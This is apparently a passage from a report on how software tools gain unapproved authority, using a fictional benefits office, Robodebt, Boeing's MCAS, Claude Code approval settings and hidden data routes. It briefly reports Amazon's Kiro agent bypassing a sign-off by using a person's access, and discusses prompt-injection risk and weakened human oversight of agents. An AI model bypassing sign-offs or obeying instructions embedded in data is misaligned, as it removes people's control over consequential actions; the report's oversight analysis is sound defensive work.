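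In the last step, the analysts ask how each unsafe command could occur and add requirements to prevent it. For example, if the service that checks approvals crashes, the payment system might accept orders anyway to avoid a backlog, so the team would require the payment system to refuse any order whose approval it cannot check. Or an officer might suspend a payment because the screen showed an old income figure, so the team would require a date beside every figure.

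Leveson and Thomas report in the handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same accident scenarios and additional ones, many involving software. However, they are advocates of their own method, and finding more scenarios does not prove that fewer accidents follow. For an advisory tool, the more modest benefit is that STPA makes a team ask who can give each command.

### Scope of practice and safety case

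In medicine, a scope of practice defines what a licensed professional may do. Liu and Liu, whose scale of clinical autonomy runs from information to self-directed management, adapt the idea to software. Their *automation scope of practice* records what a system may do and under what operating conditions. The benefits office's table of authority already covers most of the permissions. The conditions might be that a trained officer is on duty, the office has tested the model on that type of claim, and no officer has more than 60 claims a day.

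Liu and Liu also propose controls for when such conditions fail, including withholding, downgrading or suspending an action. If the queue rose above 60 claims per officer, the benefits software could stop showing recommendations and display only the file. This would slow the office down when it was busiest, so managers would be tempted to raise the limit. The document should therefore name who may change the limit.

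The *autonomy safety case* justifies a permission. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Liu and Liu's version links the authority an organisation grants to evidence from the specific deployment and to the remaining risks.

For the benefits office, the main claim might be that no suspension takes effect until an officer has judged the case. One supporting claim is that the payment system rejects orders without an approval, which test results can show. Another is that no other program can suspend payments, which requires a list of accounts with access as evidence. A third is that officers form their own view before they approve, but the office might have only its training records to support this, and they are weak evidence. Test results from another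 benefits office would not be enough, because its officers may have more time or a different screen. The safety case would then have to include the remaining risk that officers approve suspensions without judging them, and the director would have to accept that risk or reduce it.

Bosch and colleagues draw a compatible hypothesis from their interviews, which they offer for others to test. They suggest that the authority an organisation gives to AI should fit its assurance and human oversight, and that a poor fit causes either danger or unnecessary friction. Liu and Liu also want independent evaluators to examine whether their own proposals are feasible, how much work they take and how they affect care.

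### What developers ask for

Developers also use AI tools, and many want explicit limits on them. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. From the answers they identified 22 systems that developers wanted someone to build, along with four recurring conditions:

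- an explicit statement of what the system has authority to do
- provenance, meaning a record of where an output came from
- a signal when the system is uncertain
- least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions that the task requires

The benefits office's documents partly meet these conditions. The table of authority lists what the software may do, and the facts behind each score provide some provenance. But apart from the rule on missing data, the table includes nothing to show an officer how uncertain a recommendation is. The team could require the screen to show how often past claims with a similar score turned out to be in order. It could meet the last condition by denying the model's account write access to the payment system.

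Choudhuri and colleagues call the overall pattern "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft, but not the craft itself. They drew this line even around tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, which suggests that better models alone won't change it. Their reasons concerned professional identity, accountability and ownership of the work. Nobody asked benefits officers, who might draw a similar line around the decision to stop someone's income.

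The survey is better evidence of what developers want than of how common each wish is. It covered one company, where 1,193 of the 8,000 people invited responded and 860 gave usable answers. One question was directly about what AI should not handle, so it encouraged developers to name restrictions. Three language models sorted the answers into themes, and two researchers reviewed the themes and spot-checked the results. The models' results agreed closely, but all three models could have misread answers in the same way. Developers were also describing tools for their own use, and those who want strict limits on these tools may not build equally strict limits into software for others.

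### Requirements that nobody checks

These documents limit a tool's authority only if developers check the tool against them. Some organisations do not have the documents yet. A digital-platform lead in a national ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of staff used generative AI every day while the relevant policies were still being written.

Organisations can also have the right document and learn nothing from it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers. They had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

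A development team can guard against this by giving every row of the table of authority a number and at least one automated test, and by blocking any release that fails a test. A row without a test is then easy to find. In the benefits office, the rows on missing records and forbidden commands are easy to test. The requirement that an officer read the file before deciding is harder to test, because software can record that the file was open for four minutes but not whether the officer was reading it.

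## How releases and settings widen a tool's authority

A tool will change after it has been tested and approved. Developers fix faults and add features, administrators adjust settings, and suppliers replace models. Each change may be small and sensible, but together they can give the tool authority that nobody approved.

Suppose the benefits office makes four changes in a year. In March, the developers put a completed suspension order beside each "investigate" recommendation, because officers have complained about retyping claim numbers. In June, they let officers approve several orders at once. In September, after a holiday backlog, an administrator switches on an option that releases any order left unanswered for two working days. In November, a retrained model begins marking 800 claims a month for investigation instead of 500. By December, the software is suspending payments that no officer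 has looked at, although the model still only recommends "pay" or "investigate", as described in its intended-use statement.

The people who agreed to each change compared it with the previous version, and the difference was always minor. If they had compared the March release with the office's table of authority, they would have found a breach immediately, because the table prohibits the software from producing any output towards a suspension.

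Two well-documented failures followed a similar course, although neither involved modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was a flight-control function that never had an advisory role.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their payments depend on those reports. The tax office holds annual income figures from employers. The Department of Human Services had long matched the two sets of records, and when they differed, an officer made inquiries, for example by obtaining payslips. The match was advisory because officers used it only to decide what to investigate.

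Under Robodebt, the department let the match produce debts. From 2016, an online system asked people to confirm or correct their income. If they did neither, the system spread their annual income evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt, usually without an officer checking it.

Averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $600. Her annual income is $26,000, so the system treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight and owes $6,500, when in fact she owes nothing.

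The scheme grew in stages. According to a summary of the July 2023 report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department developed the proposal, the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and later budgets expanded it. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, describes a pilot in early 2015 followed by several versions under different names, including an early one with "Manual" in its title, until late 2019.

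In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites 220,439 reviews under the online programme before 2017, 681,292 under its successor from early 2017, and 247,459 under another version from October 2018. The scheme expanded well beyond its first months online, with about four in five of these reviews coming after the start of 2017, though a review did not always lead to a debt.

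By then, lawyers had warned that averaging was unlawful. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that a June 2014 minute in the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features without identifying legislation as a barrier. In November, lawyers advised a different department, Social Services, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

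Two officials inside Human Services were also uneasy in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without being tested with policy, legal or outside experts, and one of them felt too pressed for time to hold it back (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023). A senior departmental lawyer told the inquiry that he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’*, 2023). Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also rejected averaging in many cases while the scheme continued (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

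The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act.

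Robodebt is an imperfect example of authority creep, because the government wanted the automation and put the expected savings in its budget. The scheme crossed a limit set by legislation, which stayed the same while the department gave the data match more and more authority.

The scheme is still a useful warning for developers because its most important change was to remove the officer's inquiry. The department already had the tax data and the match. A reviewer looking for new features could easily approve a similar change, since deleting a check adds none and may even simplify the code. But better change control might only have produced one more warning. The department needed someone who would act on a warning and had the power to stop the next stage.

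### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose of a 737 MAX down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, so it had executive authority from the start. But its designers had limited when it could act and how far it could move the stabiliser, much as a table of authority limits an advisory tool.

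The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing widened those limits. In the original design, MCAS could act only above a certain G-force and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly as it approached a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

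The redesign also appears to have removed the G-force condition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine foreign aviation authorities, states that Boeing extended MCAS to the "low-speed and 1g environment". Passengers feel 1g in ordinary level flight, so MCAS could now act without an unusual manoeuvre.

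Boeing's safety assessment did not cover these changes. The joint review found that Boeing had analysed possible failures using Revision C of the requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

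Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds. This reasoning had some basis, because a given stabiliser angle has less effect when air flows over the tail more slowly. But it addressed only the change in speed, and other things had changed too.

The larger limit also made safety depend much more on the pilots' reaction time. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted movement within four seconds. Under the original limit, MCAS would have stopped after just over two seconds whatever the pilot did, but under the new one it could continue for more than nine. Such assumptions came from FAA guidance on reaction times, and the joint review found no studies to support that guidance.

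A hazard rating from earlier in the design had a similar effect. Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine repeated activations.

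Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had observed it during test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told his office that they did not (AIN, 2020). The joint review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expansion. The documents that other FAA staff relied on therefore still described the old version of the software.

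According to the committee's timeline, two Boeing managers approved the redesign at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty data from a single angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The sensor design, the assumptions about pilots and the missing training all contributed, so the wider limits alone do not explain the crashes. But the FAA's review of the aircraft's return to service lists those limits as a separate safety issue, "MCAS Trim Authority" (FAA, 2022).

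An American rule lets a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft reassess only the changed parts and whatever they affect. The joint review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule and that it worked well for discrete changes. The review's most useful finding for other industries is that the rule did not adequately address the cumulative effects of changes. Nor did it adequately address how people would interact with the whole aircraft. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had it. But the tanker's version took data from at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

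### When users change the setting

A tool's authority can also grow without a release if users can decide how closely to supervise it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user to approve each action, but the user can turn on full automatic approval. On Liu and Liu's scale, this change moves the agent from human-confirmed execution to delegated action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

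These figures may suggest that people review a tool's actions less as they grow used to it. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, and about 91% of their turns run without an interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is sceptical of the increase in interruptions, observing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

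Anthropic interprets them as users switching from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The interruption figures don't show whether supervision weakened. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people objected to the agent's actions less often overall. To find out, Anthropic would need to add refusals to interruptions and compare the totals. It would also help to know how many harmful actions each group missed.

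Users also interrupt for a mix of reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

There may also be a selection effect. The charts cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

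Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits if people use it more freely, but its argument is plausible for software, where developers can test code and undo most mistakes before release. Anthropic also warns that the shift towards monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it.

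The benefits office can rely less on monitoring. An officer who notices a wrongful suspension within an hour can restore the payment, but one who notices after a week may be too late to prevent missed rent. Monitoring might work for reminder letters, which the software already sends on its own. But the office set case-by-case approval as the limit for suspensions, so officers should not be able to switch it off in a settings menu.

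### Comparing each release with the approved table

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to assess and approve a change before release. To catch a gradual widening of authority, the team has to compare every release with the approved table of authority rather than the previous release. It should check five things.

| What the team compares | A change in the benefits office | How it widens the tool's authority |
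|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The model's account gains the right to create suspension orders | The software can now prepare an action that only officers could start |
| Inputs | The model begins to read officers' notes | An officer's own suspicion can come back as a higher score and look like independent evidence |
| Readers of the output | The fraud register gains access to the scores | Another program can act on a recommendation |
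| Thresholds | The score needed for "investigate" falls from 80 to 70 | The model marks claims that it used to leave alone |
| Review steps | Unanswered orders go out after two working days | Silence replaces an officer's approval |

Software can do much of this comparison. The team can store the table in a machine-readable form, export the real permissions and settings before each release, and block the release if they differ from the table. The check should include options that are present but switched off. In the invented example, an earlier release had already included the option to send unanswered orders, so the September change needed no new code and an administrator only had to tick a box.

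The comparison should treat removing a safeguard the same as adding a power. Robodebt's data match became more powerful when the department removed the officer's inquiry. A team can make such changes visible by requiring the director's approval before anyone deletes or weakens the automated test for a review step.

If any of the five has widened, the team reopens the STPA hazard analysis to review its original assumptions as well as the new code. For example, the team may have judged the risk of a wrongful suspension acceptable because an officer sees every order and the officers share about 25 marked claims a day. Batch approval undermines the first assumption, and the November model undermines the second. The joint review found that Boeing kept its assumptions in separate documents, with no obvious way to check that they still held as the design changed. The benefits office could avoid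 this by listing the assumptions beside each row of the table.

If the team concludes that a wider limit creates no new hazard, as Boeing did when it treated high speed as the critical case, it should write down the reason and have someone outside the team examine it. The director who accepted the original risks should decide whether to accept any new ones, and the team should update the table before it changes the software.

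A check at each release will still miss some changes. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. Users and their tasks were changing as well as the software. An office therefore needs to repeat the comparison on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, even if it has released nothing.

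### Model updates without a code change

A new model can change a tool's behaviour even if the surrounding code stays the same. The supplier may retrain the model, or the office may call a hosted model by a general name that the supplier later points to a newer version. The permissions, readers and review steps would still match the approved table, so an automated comparison would show no differences.

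The November model in the example has no new permission, but it marks 60% more claims. If officers still follow 98% of its "investigate" recommendations, they will suspend 784 payments a month instead of 490. They will also have less time for each file unless the office hires more people.

A new model can also change which claims are marked without changing the total. Suppose the old and new models both mark 500 claims out of the same 10,000, but only 350 of the claims are the same. The new model has stopped marking 150 claims and started marking 150 others, so different people come under suspicion even though the monthly report looks unchanged. The office should run both models on a fixed set of past claims and have officers examine those that only one model marks.

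The team should also compare the two models' wording. If the old model wrote "income records do not match" and the new one writes "clear evidence of undeclared work", officers may follow the new one more readily even though the score is the same. To run these tests, the office needs to keep the model version fixed and require the supplier to give notice before changing or retiring it.

### Predetermined changes in American law

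In the United States, a manufacturer normally must make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing an authorised medical device, which is awkward for software that its makers expect to retrain regularly. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which authorise some updates in advance. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

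A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol covering the data, retraining, performance tests and release procedure for each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes individually and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The modified device must stay within its intended use.

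The benefits office could adopt the same approach, although the FDA has no authority over it. Its director might approve quarterly retraining in advance, provided that each new model marks between 450 and 550 claims in the fixed test set, makes no more errors than the old one for any major group of claimants, and leaves the table of authority unchanged. The November model would fail if it marked 800 claims in that set. The plan would not cover a ready-made suspension order, however well the model performed.

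A series of permitted updates could still leave a tool very different from the version the director approved. If each new model could mark up to 10% more claims than its predecessor, four updates could raise the total from 500 to 732. A fixed range prevents this. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA addresses the same problem by telling manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, not just the last one they released.

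Decision support that is exempt from device regulation has no such plan, because its developer never had to make a submission. The developer still has to check each release against the four criteria for exemption. A new feature that reads scans, for example, would make an exempt program a device.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Once the high-risk rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets those requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider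 determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

An organisation that uses a system takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a city that bought software for sorting letters and used it to assess benefit claims would become the provider of a high-risk system.

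The September change in the benefits office, sending unanswered orders automatically, would weaken the human oversight required for high-risk systems. Under this test, switching that option on would probably be a substantial modification if the supplier had never planned for it. But if the supplier had described and assessed it from the beginning, the office might be able to switch it on without triggering a new assessment, even though its own director had approved only recommendations.

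The legal test depends on what the supplier assessed, not on what the office approved in the table of authority. A supplier has a commercial reason to describe its product's purpose broadly, because that leaves more room for later changes. The office therefore needs its own change control even if every update complies with the Act.

### The cost in delay

Change control slows development, and developers who expect a long review have a reason to describe their changes as minor. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function. According to the House Committee, they warned in an email of a "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. Developers who must state on a form whether a change is significant have the same reason to understate it. An automatic comparison of permissions and settings is harder to influence,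 because it does not depend on how anyone describes the change.

Reviewers also need enough time and expertise. The joint review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that certified designs on the FAA's behalf. Its members believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to safer design changes. That can't be tested, but a small office with too much to review is likely to miss some important changes.

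The office can avoid much of the delay by reserving full review for releases that widen the tool's authority. Suppose it makes 24 releases a year and four widen any of the five items in the table. Those four could each wait two weeks for a new hazard analysis, while an automatic comparison might add a few minutes to each of the other 20.

Delaying a release for review can also harm claimants. If one of the four releases also corrects a fault that makes the model mark the wrong people, about 250 more claimants could receive a mark during a two-week review. The developers could avoid some of this harm by releasing the correction separately from the feature that needs review. If they cannot separate them, the office could switch off the recommendations and let officers work from the files alone, which would be slower but need no new authority.

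The office should therefore let staff reduce the tool's authority immediately in an emergency, but require normal approval to increase it. The person on duty could turn off a faulty model or go back to an approved version without waiting for the director. Turning on automatic suspensions to clear a backlog would still need normal approval, because an office is most tempted to do without the officer's judgement when it has a backlog.

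## How other software comes to act on a recommendation

Organisations connect their programs so that staff don't have to type the same facts twice. A benefits office might share its claims data with the payment system, a fraud register and a reporting tool. Such connections often create hidden routes by which other software acts on a recommendation, and the people who build them may not realise that they are changing who decides.

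### Undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, describes the general problem. Technical debt is the long-term burden created by building software quickly. One source is the *undeclared consumer*, a program that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Undeclared consumers appear when a model writes its predictions to files, logs or services that other teams can read freely, and engineers under deadline pressure use the most convenient signal.

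The paper treats undeclared consumers mainly as a maintenance problem. Once a second program depends on a model, any change to the model can disrupt that program, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a payments program holds every payment with a score of 80 or more. The model's developers find that its scores are too low, so they raise them all by ten points and move their own threshold from 80 to 90. Officers see the same recommendations as before, but the payments program still uses 80, so it starts to hold payments for people whose old scores were as low as 70.

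An undeclared consumer gives a tool more authority only if it changes what happens to a case. The payments program in the example does so by suspending people's income. A program that counts recommendations for a monthly report may be a nuisance to the developers, but it does not affect claimants.

### How the routes arise

Many hidden routes could begin with a column in a shared database. The benefits model's developers store each score beside the claim so that the officer's screen can display it. The payments team already reads the same table for bank details. After several cases in which an officer stopped a payment a day too late, a payments programmer changes a scheduled job, which runs automatically every night, so that it holds any payment whose claim scores at least 80. The change takes an afternoon and passes the payments team's release review. The model's developers don't review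 it because their own software hasn't changed.

This route could go unnoticed for a long time. At the earlier figures of 500 marked claims and 490 suspensions a month, officers decline to suspend only ten of the payments the job has held, and the payments team could mistake those ten holds for ordinary delays. The more closely officers follow the model, the harder it is to notice that a program now acts before they decide.

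Exports and webhooks copy the recommendation out of the database. An export is a file that one program produces for others to read, and a webhook is a message that a program sends automatically when something happens. If the claims system sends a webhook whenever a claim becomes "investigate", the fraud register could freeze the claimant's other benefits within seconds. Exported copies are also hard to correct. If an officer clears a claimant on Tuesday, the register might still hold Monday's "investigate", and that mark may stay there permanently if the daily export lists only new marks.

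A recommendation can also lose its label when it passes between systems. A field named "model recommendation" in one system may appear in another as "investigate = Y", which a programmer could reasonably take for an officer's decision. Sculley and colleagues criticise storing model outputs as plain numbers. They argue that a prediction should include information about the model that produced it and how other software should use it. The benefits office could attach "not yet reviewed by an officer" to each score, although a receiving program could still ignore the label.

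A script that clicks "accept" is harder to find because it produces a valid approval. Offices often use software that operates a screen as a person would, particularly when an old system has no other interface. An officer with sixty similar approvals to make might set up such a script, or a manager might commission one to clear a backlog. The payment system receives each order under the officer's name and accepts it. Amazon's Kiro agent, described earlier, also bypassed a sign-off by using a person's access.

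### Recommendations as text for another model

Language models create undeclared consumers that a search of the code may not find. In an older system, a programmer who wanted the benefits score usually had to name it in the code, so colleagues could find where it was used by searching for the name. A program that sends the whole case file to a language model uses the score without naming it. If the benefits office later adds the recommendation to the case file, every such program starts using it that day without any change to its code.

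The second model may also treat the recommendation as an instruction. Suppose it is a language model that prepares the day's payment instructions from case notes, and one note reads "Investigate: suspend payment until income is confirmed". The benefits model wrote that sentence for an officer, who could disagree with it. The second model might just add the suspension to the payment instructions.

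In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) examine a closely related risk in teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, where AI can write database queries for the analysts. The data include file names, web addresses and email subjects that an attacker may have written, so the researchers want systems to treat such text as evidence and never as instructions. A recommendation from another model deserves the same caution, even though nobody wrote it with bad intent.

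De La Cruz and colleagues propose a design that separates planning from execution. The AI proposes a query, and an intermediary program called a broker checks it against approved templates and rules before running it with read-only access. Sensitive searches also need a person's approval. They claim only that the design is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation, so their proposal is not yet evidence that brokers work in daily use.

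Read-only access also doesn't limit how other software uses the answer. The researchers point out that a read-only query can still produce a misleading interpretation. If another program reads that interpretation and disables a user's account, the first system has contributed to the disabling without changing anything itself. In the insurance example of Kurady and colleagues, several steps similarly combined to keep an account away from a senior reviewer, although each stayed within its remit. An organisation therefore has to examine the whole chain, including the programs that only read and summarise.

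### When a tool learns from its own advice

Developers often use officers' decisions as training labels, the answers from which a new version of the model learns. If officers mostly follow the model, these labels mostly repeat its advice.

Suppose a thorough inquiry would find a real problem in 300 of the 500 claims the model marks each month, and officers suspend payment on 490 of them. If the developers treat every suspension as proof of a bad claim, at least 190 of the 490 labels are wrong. A new model that marked the same 500 claims would appear to be correct on 98% of them, when it was correct on only 60%. Officers paid nearly all of the other 9,500 claims, so the data record those as sound, including any bad claims that the model missed.

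Sculley and colleagues call this a *direct feedback loop*, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The benefits office could do both by having officers investigate 100 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the recommendation. It should also use inquiry findings as labels, because a suspension only records that somebody was suspicious. The random sample would take officers away from the queue, but without it the developers would learn very little about the claims the model does not flag.

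Two systems can also influence each other through the world outside them, which the paper calls a *hidden feedback loop*. A claimant whose payment stops because of a model's recommendation may miss the rent, and the housing department records the arrears. If the benefits model counts arrears as a sign of risk, its earlier recommendation has helped raise the claimant's next score. A diagram of the software would not show the whole loop, because the missed rent payment happens outside the software.

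### A test for hidden routes

A team can look for hidden routes systematically by drawing the system as a *directed graph*, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are programs, tables, files, screens and the steps that people carry out. An arrow runs from one point to another if information or a command can pass that way. The test then has five steps:

1. Mark the tool's output, every effect, and every step in which a person authorises an effect in a particular case.
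2. Choose one effect and delete the steps that authorise it.
3. Start at the output and follow every arrow to the points it leads to. Do the same from each new point until there are no new points to reach, and note how the search arrived at each one.
4. If the search reaches the effect, use the notes to trace the path back to the output. The path is a hidden route unless the approved design includes it.
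5. Put the deleted steps back and repeat the search for the next effect.

The authorisation steps should form what graph theory calls a *cut*, a set of points whose removal leaves no path from the output to the effect. The time each search takes grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows, so a computer can quickly check a system with thousands of connections.

The relevant part of the benefits office has seven arrows:

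| From | To |
|---|---|
| Model's output | Score column in the claims table |
| Score column in the claims table | Officer's screen |
| Score column in the claims table | Nightly payments job |
| Officer's screen | Officer's approval of the suspension |
| Officer's approval of the suspension | Payment system |
| Nightly payments job | Payment system |
| Payment system | Suspended payment |

The team deletes the officer's approval and searches from the model's output. The search reaches the score column, then the officer's screen and the nightly job. With the approval deleted, nothing leads on from the screen, but the nightly job leads to the payment system and then to the suspended payment, so the office has a hidden route. If the payments team then changes the job so that it no longer reads the score column, a second search ends at the officer's screen, and the only remaining way to a suspension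 is through an officer.

The team has to test each effect separately because approval of one action doesn't authorise another. For example, the model's recommendation may lead the software to draft a letter asking for a payslip, which an officer approves. If no payslip arrives within 14 days, the payment system automatically suspends the payment, although nobody approved the suspension. If the team deleted every approval at once, it would also delete the approval of the letter, and the search would miss this route.

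It is equally important to delete only the approval step from the graph and keep the officer, because officers also use recommendations in other ways. For example, an officer may download a list of marked claims for a colleague, and a route may run through that download. A script that clicks "accept" needs its own arrow from the screen to the payment system, because no person makes those approvals.

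To find feedback into training, the team leaves every step in place and checks whether any path leads from the model's output to its training data. This feedback usually passes through officers' decisions, so a search that deletes those decisions would usually miss it.

The test can raise false alarms. For example, the nightly job might read each claim's entire row but use only the bank details. An arrow shows only that the score could influence the job, so the team still has to find out whether it does. The test also treats every approval as genuine, so it would not catch an officer who approves suspensions within two seconds.

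### Where the graph comes from

The graph is easy to search but hard to draw, because the approved design omits hidden routes. The team therefore needs several kinds of evidence from the running system, since each kind is incomplete.

*Data lineage records* show which tables each job read and wrote. Many data platforms collect them automatically, so they are a good place to start. They may show that the nightly job reads the claims table but not that it uses the score column. They also miss any program that runs outside the platform, and they usually don't track a file after it leaves the platform.

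Database access logs can reveal programs that the lineage records miss, because the logs record reads by any program. A team could list every account that read the score column in the past year and ask each account's owner why. If ten programs share one account, though, the log may not show which of them read the score. A job that runs once a year won't appear in logs that the office keeps for 90 days. A program that reads a backup copy of the table won't appear either, unless the office logs access to the copy too.

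Each time developers build a new version of a program, an automatic check can reject it if it refers to the score column and is not on an approved list. This catches the connection before it goes live. Sculley and colleagues explain that such checks are less common for data than for code because compilers and similar tools already trace dependencies between pieces of code, while few tools did the same for data when they wrote. They describe one system in which engineers label data sources and model inputs, and automatic checks confirm that every dependency has a label. The software can then trace the whole tree of dependencies.

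Such a rule covers only the code it runs on, so it would miss a supplier's product or another department's program. It would also miss a query that selects every column without naming any, and a language model that receives the whole case file.

The code check, like the comparison of settings before a release, should cover connections that are switched off. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An old option that sends recommendations straight to the payment system should therefore appear in the graph, marked as off.

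The team can also run two invented claimants through a test copy of the system. They are identical except for a distinctive reference number, but one is given a score of 20 and the other a score of 90. No officer touches either claim. After the nightly and monthly jobs have run, the team searches every connected system for both reference numbers and checks both payments. If only the claimant with the higher score has lost a payment, the score caused the loss. The test also resolves the false alarm about a job that reads the score but ignores it.

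A synthetic case can reveal only connections that exist in the test copy. Offices often leave out links to outside partners to keep invented claimants out of real fraud registers. Some connections also operate only under particular conditions. If the payments job applied its rule only to payments above £500, a test claimant due £400 would not trigger the rule.

None of these methods works well for spreadsheets and manual copying. Suppose a team leader downloads the marked claims every Friday, deletes a few columns and emails the spreadsheet to the payments team, where a clerk uploads it as a list of payments to hold. People handle the list at every stage, but none of them assesses the individual claims. The access log shows an authorised person reading the data. The lineage record ends at the download, the code contains no link between the two systems, and the synthetic case never reaches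 the spreadsheet because nobody does the Friday download in the test system.

Working backwards from the payments is more likely to expose this route. The office can list every payment suspended last month and check that an officer approved each suspension before the payment stopped. The date matters because an officer may approve a suspension the morning after a program has imposed it. This check finds unapproved suspensions however the recommendation reached the payment system, although it would miss those a script approved using an officer's login. The team should also ask the clerks where their lists come from, since they may be the only people who know.

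### The inventory of uses

Banks have long faced a similar problem, because one model's estimates can feed many decisions. The current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 version in April. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

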